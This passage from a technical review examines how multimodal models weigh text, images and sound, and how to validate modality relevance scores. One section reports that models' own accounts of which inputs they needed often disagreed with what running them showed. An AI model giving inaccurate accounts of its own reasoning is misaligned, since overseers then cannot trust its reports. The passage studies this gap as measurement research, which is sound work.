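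They first gave six models from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families each picture and each text separately. For each answer they computed the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero if the model puts all its probability on one word and rises as the probability spreads out. If Hₜ is the entropy with the text alone and Hᵥ the entropy with the picture alone, the relative uncertainty is

ΔH = 2(Hₜ − Hᵥ) / (Hₜ + Hᵥ)

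ΔH ranges from −2, when the model is uncertain only about the picture, to +2, when it is uncertain only about the text. Entropies of 0.5 for the text and 1.5 for the picture give a ΔH of −1. In all six models, the probability of following the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. In one example, a model followed an easy text but switched to the picture when the text became hard and the picture stayed the same, which suggests that the difficulty itself drives the choice.

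This is good evidence that performance on single modalities predicts preference, but the predictor is uncertainty, not accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues compared the models' overall preferences, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly from each input alone. Accuracy on those questions is 100% for both modalities, so it can't predict which modality the model will follow.

The formula has a weakness when both entropies are tiny. Values of 0.001 and 0.003 also give −1, though the model is almost certain in both cases. However, when Zhang and colleagues split the cases into high and low total entropy, the same decline appeared in both halves.

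Zhang and colleagues call the value of ΔH at which a model follows text and picture equally often its balance point, and this value differed among the six models. It was near or above zero for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, which still followed the picture when the text was somewhat easier for them. Text was the easier input on average for most of the six models, yet the Qwen models preferred the picture. The relative uncertainty therefore predicts how one model's choice shifts from question to question much better than it predicts which modality a model prefers overall.

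### Models that take text, images and sound

Yan, Cao and colleagues ran a three-way conflict test on ten models in April 2026 (*Beyond Text-Dominance*). Each of the 1,000 examples combines a sentence, an image and a sound from different categories, such as animals, vehicles and musical instruments. The model must choose which of three options, each matching one input, best describes what the example is "mainly about".

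Eight of the ten models chose the image's option more than half the time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 82% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image in 72% and the text in only 7%. The other two models, Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 and Qwen3-Omni, chose the text in 52%. Every model chose the sound in less than 21% of cases, and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 did so in 1%.

The text in this test nearly repeats its option, so if the option is "bird squawking", the sentence is "the bird is squawking". A model given only the sentence would hardly ever get it wrong, so text probably had the highest single-modality accuracy, but most models followed the image. The neglect of sound is harder to interpret. The models may recognise sounds poorly, in which case their preference agrees with their performance, or they may recognise them well and ignore them. Measuring their accuracy on the sounds alone would distinguish the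 two.

When Yan and colleagues left out the sound, all ten models chose the image more often than the text, including the two that had preferred text in the three-way test. Ranking text and image by those two models' single-modality accuracy gives the same order with or without sound, so it can't match their preferences in both tests.

In *Tri-PvP* (September 2026), Piao, Chen and colleagues point out that tests of this kind mix up the modality with the form of the evidence. A photograph shows a dog directly, while a sentence states that there is one. They reported results for five models on 2,000 sets of conflicting labels, each in four versions. The image was either a photograph or a written statement shown as a picture, the sound was either a recording or a spoken statement, and the text was always a statement. The models answered in their own words, and another language model classified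 the answers, agreeing with human checks 97.1% of the time.

The image was the most common choice in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and version. But the form of the evidence made a large difference:

- Gemma 4 E4B followed the sound in 0.9% of cases when it was a recording and 25.4% when it was speech, with a photograph as the image in both versions.
- Qwen2.5-Omni followed the image in 49.7% of cases when it was a photograph and 12.7% when it was a written statement, with speech as the sound.

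Piao and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the encoders were trained, since audio encoders often learn to transcribe speech and image encoders learn to recognise what pictures show. If they are right, preference depends partly on which kinds of content a model recognises well. "Accuracy on audio" would then be too broad a measure, because the same model may understand speech but be poor at recognising a barking dog.

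Accuracy on single inputs can't explain the effect of input order, because a test with one input would give the same result whatever the order. With a written statement as the image and speech as the sound, Gemma 4 E4B followed the image in 75.9% of cases when it came first, 17.4% when it came between the other two inputs and 46.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5-Omni instead favoured whichever input came last, just before the question.

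Neither test has a right answer, because nothing makes one input more trustworthy than the others. Piao and colleagues therefore regard pointing out the conflict as the best response. When all three inputs were statements, Qwen2.5-Omni gave an answer that favored none of them in 60.1% of cases. The multiple-choice test of Yan and colleagues has no option for pointing out the conflict, so models may have chosen an answer in some cases where they would otherwise have mentioned it.

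A conflict test can also exaggerate how much a model relies on one modality. Suppose an image always adds 3 to the log-odds of the answer it supports, and a text always adds 2. The model will select the image's answer in 100% of conflicts, even though the text supplies 40% of the evidence when the two agree.

Errors on ordinary examples give some idea of what happens without a deliberate conflict. Kim and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni and Gemma 3n on the 7,442 clips of CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotions, without training either model on them. With face and voice together, both models made errors much like those they made from the face alone and unlike those from the voice alone. For instance, Gemma 3n very often wrongly answered "neutral" when it had only the voice, but this tendency almost disappeared when it also had the face. The face therefore dominated in these models, although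 small jointly trained networks had neglected video on the same dataset.

### The same problem as text and as a picture

IsoBench, a benchmark that Javadov and colleagues used in their September 2026 study, presents each problem in two forms with the same information. In one task, the model must find the largest possible flow through a network, given either as a table of numbers or as a drawing. Neither form tells more about the answer, so any difference in accuracy comes from the model. These are results for five of the ten models on 128 problems, in per cent:

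| Model | Table only | Drawing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 73.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.3 | 39.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 71.9 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 71.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.6 | 55.5 | 59.4 |

Most models do nearly as well with both forms as with their better one alone, which is what we'd expect if they followed the better one. GPT-5.6 Terra is an exception. Adding the drawing to the table lowered its score by almost 19 points. Unreadable answers count as wrong, which may explain part of the drop, but a model that always followed its better input would not lose so much.

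Javadov and colleagues also checked which single input reproduces the answer that a model gives with both. Across the eight open-weight models, only the table did so on 29.7% of the flow problems, only the drawing on 5.9%, and either one on 55.6%. These figures agree with the accuracies, but partly because the accuracies limit how often the answers can match. Qwen3.5 27B is right on every problem with the table and on 99.2% with both, so those answers must match at least 99.2% of the time. With the drawing alone it is right on 71.1%, so its answers can match on at most 72%. These limits hold however the model uses the two inputs together. The table would reproduce the answer just as often if the model had used the drawing on every problem where it could read it.

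### Asking the model which inputs it needed

Unlike a small classifier, a language model can be prompted to report what it would have answered from each input alone. Javadov and colleagues did this while giving a model both inputs, then ran it on each input separately and compared its reports with its actual answers. An answer counts as needing only text if only the plot summary gives the same genres as both inputs together, and as needing both inputs if neither alone gives those genres.

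For the film task, the results for all ten models together were:

| Input that gives the same answer | Stated by the models (%) | Found by running them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 48.8 | 25.5 |
| Only the image | 8.3 | 16.9 |
| Either one | 28.6 | 19.6 |
| Neither one alone | 14.3 | 38.0 |

The models named text alone as the input they needed almost twice as often as the test confirmed, and greatly understated how often they needed both inputs. They were no better at predicting the effect of an input they hadn't been given. In the median result for the film task, a model given one input predicted that adding the other would change its answer in 9.6% of cases, but the answer changed in 70.1%. The actual rate of change was higher than the predicted rate in 78 of 80 combinations of model, task and available input, and equal to it in the other two.

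The film figures exaggerate the effect of the missing input, because a single added or dropped genre counts as a change. Among the open-weight models, asking for the self-report without changing the inputs changed the genres in a median of 59.8% of single-input cases. Restoring the missing input changed them in 60.6% when the prompt format stayed the same, so much of the 70.1% may reflect unstable answers. The evidence is stronger for the flow problems, where the models almost never predicted a change. There, restoring the other form changed 26.0% of answers under a fixed format, while asking for the self-report changed 17.4%.

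The models' accounts did better in a small test of 55 driving questions. Each question came with six camera views, which Javadov and colleagues split into two sets of three. Human annotators marked the view containing the answer, and accuracy was a median of 27.9 points higher with the set that included that view. When a model's account named one set as decisive, that set included the marked view 97.3% of the time. When running the model on each set pointed to only one set, that set included the marked view 86.9% of the time.

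A model's account can thus show where the evidence is without reliably showing what the model would do if that evidence were missing. In the driving test, a model could name the right cameras by looking for the answer in the pictures, even if its own answer had not depended on them.

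## When does agreement support an explanation of the model?

Like a model's own account of its answers, a relevance score that agrees with unimodal accuracy may not show what the joint model depends on. Written out, the reasoning behind the accuracy check is:

1. Unimodal accuracy shows which modalities carry information about the label.
2. A joint model that predicts well relies on the modalities that carry the information.
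3. The relevance scores match the unimodal accuracies.
4. So the relevance scores describe what the joint model relies on.

Varshneya and colleagues offer this kind of match as validation of InTense. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* applies the same reasoning to scores during training. When video's accuracy rises quickly on CREMA-D, its contribution score temporarily overtakes audio's. The paper counts this as validation, although the score's formula includes the trend in accuracy.

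### Do the premises hold?

The first premise holds in only one direction. High accuracy shows that a modality carries information about the label, but low accuracy doesn't show that the modality is unimportant. Its encoder may be weak, or the modality may matter only through an interaction or as a suppressor.

The second premise is much weaker, because an accurate model can ignore an informative input. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi, 2024) gives an example in which a dataset contains racial bias, but people's addresses and medical histories reveal so much about their race that a model can predict well without using race. A faithful score for race is then zero, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the data contain no bias.

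A model with the lowest achievable error can also use an input it doesn't need. If we replace that input's values without retraining the model, its predictions change and its error rises. But a new model trained without the input can have an error as low as before. De Marchi and colleagues conclude that only retraining is sure to identify the inputs that matter in the process behind the data. By the same reasoning, retraining can miss what a particular model uses. Unimodal accuracy has this limitation because it always comes from newly trained models.

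A stronger version of the second premise holds. If the joint model is more accurate than any model could be without the voice, it must use the voice. Researchers can approximate this test by training the best model they can on the words and face alone. But unimodal accuracies aren't enough for this test, because it requires accuracies for combinations of modalities.

Direct tests support the third premise only loosely. The relevance scores matched the unimodal accuracies better in rank order than in size, and text ranked first every time.

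### A procedure that never looks at the joint model

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Suppose someone trains a separate model on each modality, subtracts the accuracy of guessing, and reports each modality's share of the total as its "relevance score". These scores agree perfectly with the unimodal accuracies, but the procedure doesn't use the joint model at all. If a joint model trained on the same clips ignored the words completely, the words would still get the same score. The check can even favour scores copied from unimodal accuracies over a correct explanation, as it would for the CREMA-D model that had largely neglected video.

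A real method comes fairly close to this imaginary one. Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, trained a network to estimate Shapley values from a table of inputs and a model's predictions for them, without running the model on altered inputs. Across 11 datasets, the correlations between its estimates and the Shapley values of random forests ranged from 0.098 to 0.897, with a median of 0.443. Fonseca and Stoyanovich don't claim that the method examined the forests, though someone who saw only the best dataset might think it had. They point out that different models can make identical predictions and still have different Shapley values, so no method with this little access can recover the values of a particular model.

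Agreement is still evidence against some ways of being wrong. Suppose we have four modalities with clearly different unimodal accuracies, and a new method that is either faithful to the joint model, pure noise, or a copy of what the data show. Noise puts four modalities in the right order one time in 24, and a copy always does. How often a faithful method does so depends on the circumstances. Let's say 80% of the time if we know that the modalities are nearly independent given the label, the encoders match and the joint model trained well, and 40% if we know none of this. With invented starting beliefs, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities in per cent:

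| The method is | Before the check | Agrees, conditions known | Agrees, conditions unknown | Disagrees, conditions known | Disagrees, conditions unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 40 | 60 | 42 | 17 | 39 |
| Noise | 40 | 3 | 4 | 83 | 61 |
| A copy of the data | 20 | 37 | 53 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement nearly rules out noise in both situations. It never helps us tell a faithful method from a copy, and it makes the copy relatively more likely. When we don't know whether the conditions hold, the probability that the method is faithful barely changes, whether or not we find agreement.

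Comparing relevance scores with unimodal accuracy can reveal distortion caused by scale, as in early versions of InTense. But if the distortion favours text, the comparison will reveal it only on data where another modality predicts better than text.

### What "important" means

Some researchers would reply that a score should reflect the data, which would make copying the data less of a fault. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trace part of this dispute to two versions of the Shapley value. Both are computed from the model's output, but they fill in missing inputs differently. The interventional version draws them independently of the known inputs, while the observational version draws them as they usually occur alongside those inputs.

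Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. Both inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.8, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. In the observational version, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, because x₂ predicts x₁, and learning it second adds nothing. The average of these two contributions is 0.4, so x₂ gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

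Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index got no interventional credit but some observational credit, because it correlates with inputs the model uses.

The researchers argue that the choice between the interventional and observational versions depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan by a bank wants to know what would change the model's prediction. In a test on loan data, the researchers set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. A biologist looking for genes behind a drug response cares little about any particular model. The researchers simulated a response that depended on 40 of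 1,000 genes and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40. Another drawback of the interventional version is that it can test the model on impossible cases by combining inputs that never occur together.

Unimodal accuracy is closer to the observational version, which uses the joint model's expected output given only the voice. A voice-only model trained to imitate the joint model would learn this expected output. Unimodal accuracy is further removed from the joint model because it uses the true label instead of that model's output.

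Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should mark an input as important only if the input and the target are statistically dependent. They call this the statistical association property. Wilming and colleagues had earlier distinguished inputs that influence a model from inputs related to the target, and argued that a method should mark only those related to the target. They reason that people use explanations to find faults in models, form scientific hypotheses and choose interventions, and that a suppressor can mislead them in all three. For instance, a hiring model's weight on a protected attribute may remove that attribute's effect from another input. Someone who sees the weight may conclude that the model discriminates, even though the weight makes the model less dependent on the attribute.

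Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use an input. In their simplest example, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds the two inputs to recover y exactly. If something in the world changes x₂, x₁ changes too and the output stays the same. If a researcher changes only the value of x₂ given to the model, the output changes. The model therefore depends on x₂ under the second test but not the first. Reliance follows the second test, which is the right one for predicting what happens when a microphone fails or someone tampers with a recording.

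The association property is also weaker than the accuracy check. It rules out a high score for an input unrelated to the target, but it doesn't require a high score for every related input or specify how large scores should be. Under this property, a high score for a modality that has no association with the label is an error, but a low score for an accurate modality isn't, and a high correlation between scores and accuracies is not a particular strength.

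Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept the association property but argue that examining one variable at a time isn't enough. Scores based on single inputs satisfy the property but miss information that the inputs carry only in combination, as under the XOR rule.

Ordinary Shapley values do consider combinations, but they can make a suppressor look protective. In the paper's main example, a patient eats breakfast before a test for diabetes, and the blood glucose reading is

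G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, in grams, and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic patient who ate nothing, and also of a healthy patient who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, a bigger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely, and the Shapley values for carbohydrate suggest that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

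Martin and Haufe's solution is to treat the other inputs as if someone had set them by intervention, instead of conditioning on their observed values. The importance of input j given a set S of other inputs becomes

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where do(S) means setting the inputs in S from outside, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Setting the glucose level this way breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrate gets no credit. The benefit of knowing about breakfast goes to glucose, because it makes the reading more informative. The calculation requires a causal graph of the variables, which is hard to obtain in general, and the method doesn't yet extend to data such as images, where a pixel has no fixed meaning. It also explains the target instead of a given trained model, so even a perfect result would not show what a particular joint model relies on.

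Unimodal accuracy is a fair test of relevance scores if importance means a modality's own association with the label, but not if it means how much the model relies on that modality. Even in the first case, it mainly tests whether a method wrongly marks unrelated modalities as important. People auditing a deployed model usually need to know what the model relies on, though they also need to understand the data to judge whether that reliance is a problem.

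### Change the model's reliance

Comparing two models that rely on different things is a direct way to expose a score that only mirrors the data. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into each of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same 100,000 images.

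They first confirmed that the networks differed. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, close to guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. They then took the importance that each method gave the object's pixels in the object network and subtracted the importance it gave them in the scene network. The subtraction matters because a method that always outputs zero would do very well on a test that only rewarded low scores on unimportant pixels, but it gets a contrast of zero here.

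The researchers also trained networks to classify scenes, varying the number of scene classes with dogs from one to all ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had one, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, tracked this decline in the dog's importance well. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed.

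*Which Modality Decides?* applies the same idea to modalities. One classifier reports the number in an image, another reports the number in a text, and a third has to report both, as one of 100 classes. A model given only one of the numbers could be right at most 10% of the time, so for this third classifier the two modalities are equally accurate alone and equally necessary. A much higher relevance score for either one would suggest that the method is biased.

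These experiments still don't rule out a score that copies unimodal accuracy, because the labels change along with the model. An object-only network predicts object labels well and scene labels no better than chance, so a score that copied those accuracies would also shift in the right direction. A stricter test would also keep the labels fixed. The two late-fusion models for CREMA-D come close, since they share clips and labels but differ in how training balanced sound and video. A researcher could sharpen the contrast by training one model with the voice replaced by another clip's voice in most steps, and the other with the words replaced in the same way. A faithful score would have to differ between the two models, even though the unimodal accuracies being copied would be identical.

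### Randomise the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo et al. (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. The explanations from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM did not. The latter two methods therefore could not have been describing what the network had learned. The researchers compare such methods to an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in an image without using any model.

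For Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the importance rankings stayed similar after randomisation if signs were ignored, but their correlation with the original rankings dropped to zero almost immediately once signs were included. Scores for whole modalities are often sums of absolute values, so they could keep the part that reflects the input and lose the part that reflects the model.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Relevance scores copied from unimodal accuracies would pass this test, because those accuracies fall to chance when the labels are shuffled, but would fail the weight test, because randomising the joint model's weights doesn't change them. The weight test is therefore more useful for ruling out copying.

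A method can fail the weight test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar explanations could be correct for both. They designed tasks that avoid this, such as pictures with both a digit and a shape, where one network identifies the digit and another the shape. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a different result on a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that methods can also fail for other reasons, including the removal of signs before the comparison.

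Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence that the scores describe the model. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did. The modalities also need not receive equal shares of relevance after randomisation, since a random network may respond more to an encoder with 768 outputs than to one with 64. Researchers would need to measure how much the random network relies on each modality and check whether the scores track it.

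### Plant a shortcut, with a control

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* why a planted shortcut needs a control. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half the pictures of each animal, and in the third, there was no watermark. Networks trained in the first setting learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture, was 92% when the watermark indicated the class but 79% when it didn't. Networks trained in the second setting stayed near 89% in both cases.

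The researchers then applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area had about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%. A researcher who tested only the first group would have concluded that the methods detected the shortcut.

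Part of the effect came from the numbers used to represent brightness. When the researchers coded dark pixels with high numbers instead of low ones, two of the methods gave the watermark less importance than the plain picture, although the pictures looked the same.

This is strong evidence against treating a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the scores are completely independent of the model. Watermarks scored highest in networks trained without them, and across all three settings the type of training explained 8% to 31% of the variation in scores. Networks in the second group may also have used the watermark as a suppressor, to recover the picture underneath. The five methods score pixels using gradients or relevance propagation, so the result may not apply to methods that swap whole modalities.

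A multimodal version of this test would train one joint model on clips where the angry ones have a tone added to the soundtrack, and another on clips where the tone is added at random. Both models would then receive the same test clips, all with the tone. If the voice's relevance score rises equally for both, the method is responding to the tone itself, not to the shortcut the first model learned between the tone and anger.

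### Change one modality and measure the output

The most direct test is to replace the voice in each clip with the voice from another clip and measure how much the joint model's output changes. This estimates the model's reliance on voice without a second training run. It's better to measure the change in output than the change in accuracy, and Amit and colleagues attribute inconsistent findings in earlier studies to a dependence on accuracy.

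The test is nearly circular for methods that compute their scores by replacing a modality's input. Researchers can make it more independent by using a different kind of replacement from the method's own, such as generated voices if the method uses blanks. If the results differ greatly, the score depends on the replacement, and no single number describes how much the model relies on a modality.

Haufe and colleagues object that removal tests give higher scores to methods that mark suppressors as relevant, since removing suppressors makes predictions worse. The objection is fair if the aim is to find inputs related to the target, but a test of what the model relies on should credit these methods, because the model does depend on suppressors.

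### Why an average says little about one prediction

Unimodal accuracy is one number per modality for a whole test set, while many relevance methods give a separate score for every case. Suppose a method produces correct scores for 1,000 clips, and someone shuffles them so that each clip gets another clip's scores. The average scores and their agreement with unimodal accuracy stay the same, but most of the individual explanations are now wrong.

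Wei, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multimodal Cooperation via Sample-level Modality Valuation*, give an example with two clips of motorcycling. In one, the motorcycle is hard to see, and in the other its wheel is clearly visible, so the more useful modality may differ although the label is the same. They compute Shapley values for each clip, with a payoff equal to the number of modalities available if the prediction is right and zero if it is wrong. If the model is right with sound alone and with both modalities, but wrong with video alone, the values are

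sound: ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 1.5

video: ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 1) = 0.5

If half the clips have these values and the other half have them reversed, both averages are 1, and the model appears to balance its modalities even though it doesn't on any single clip. Wei and colleagues built MM-Debiased, a dataset of 12,840 clips in which the average contributions are nearly equal but individual clips still differ. Training methods that only correct an imbalance across the whole dataset did poorly on it.

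Under this payoff, both modalities also get a score of 1 in a single case if either alone would give the right answer (redundancy) or if the model needs both (interaction). Only the model's predictions with each modality alone distinguish the two.

Checking an individual score requires evidence about that case, such as how the output for a clip changes when the voice in it changes. *Characterizing the Predictive Impact of Modalities with Supervised Latent-Variable Modeling* (2026) finds that modality relevance can vary considerably between hospital cases in the same dataset, and calls validation without ground truth "an open problem".

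### Reading the four combinations

Over a whole dataset, a modality's relevance score and unimodal accuracy can each be high or low compared with those of the other modalities. The causes below apply when both numbers are precise enough to rank the modalities. Swapping means replacing a modality's content with content from other cases and measuring how much the joint model's output changes.

| Relevance score | Unimodal accuracy | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
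|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model relies on an informative modality, or the score mirrors the data or the input while the model relies on something else. | Swap the modality. A large change supports the score. Then train a second model on the same data and labels with different reliance, and see whether the score follows. |
| High | Low | The modality matters through an interaction or as a suppressor, the joint model neglected a better modality, the unimodal encoder is weak, or the score is an artefact of scale. | Swap the modality. Little change points to an artefact. After a large change, retrain the unimodal model with a better encoder, then train on combinations. A gain over the other modalities alone points to an interaction or suppressor. A joint model that does worse than the best unimodal model points to neglect. |
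| Low | High | Other modalities carry the same information, the joint model neglected this one, or the score missed real reliance. | Swap the modality. A large change means the score is wrong. After a small change, compare the joint model with the best unimodal model and with an average of separately trained models. A clear shortfall points to neglect. If there is none, retrain without the modality. Unchanged accuracy points to redundancy. |
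| Low | Low | The modality is uninformative and unused, it holds information that the joint model failed to learn, or both measurements missed its role in an interaction. | Swap the modality. A large change means the score missed its role. After a small change, train stronger models on all modalities, with and without this one. A gain from including it reveals unused information. |
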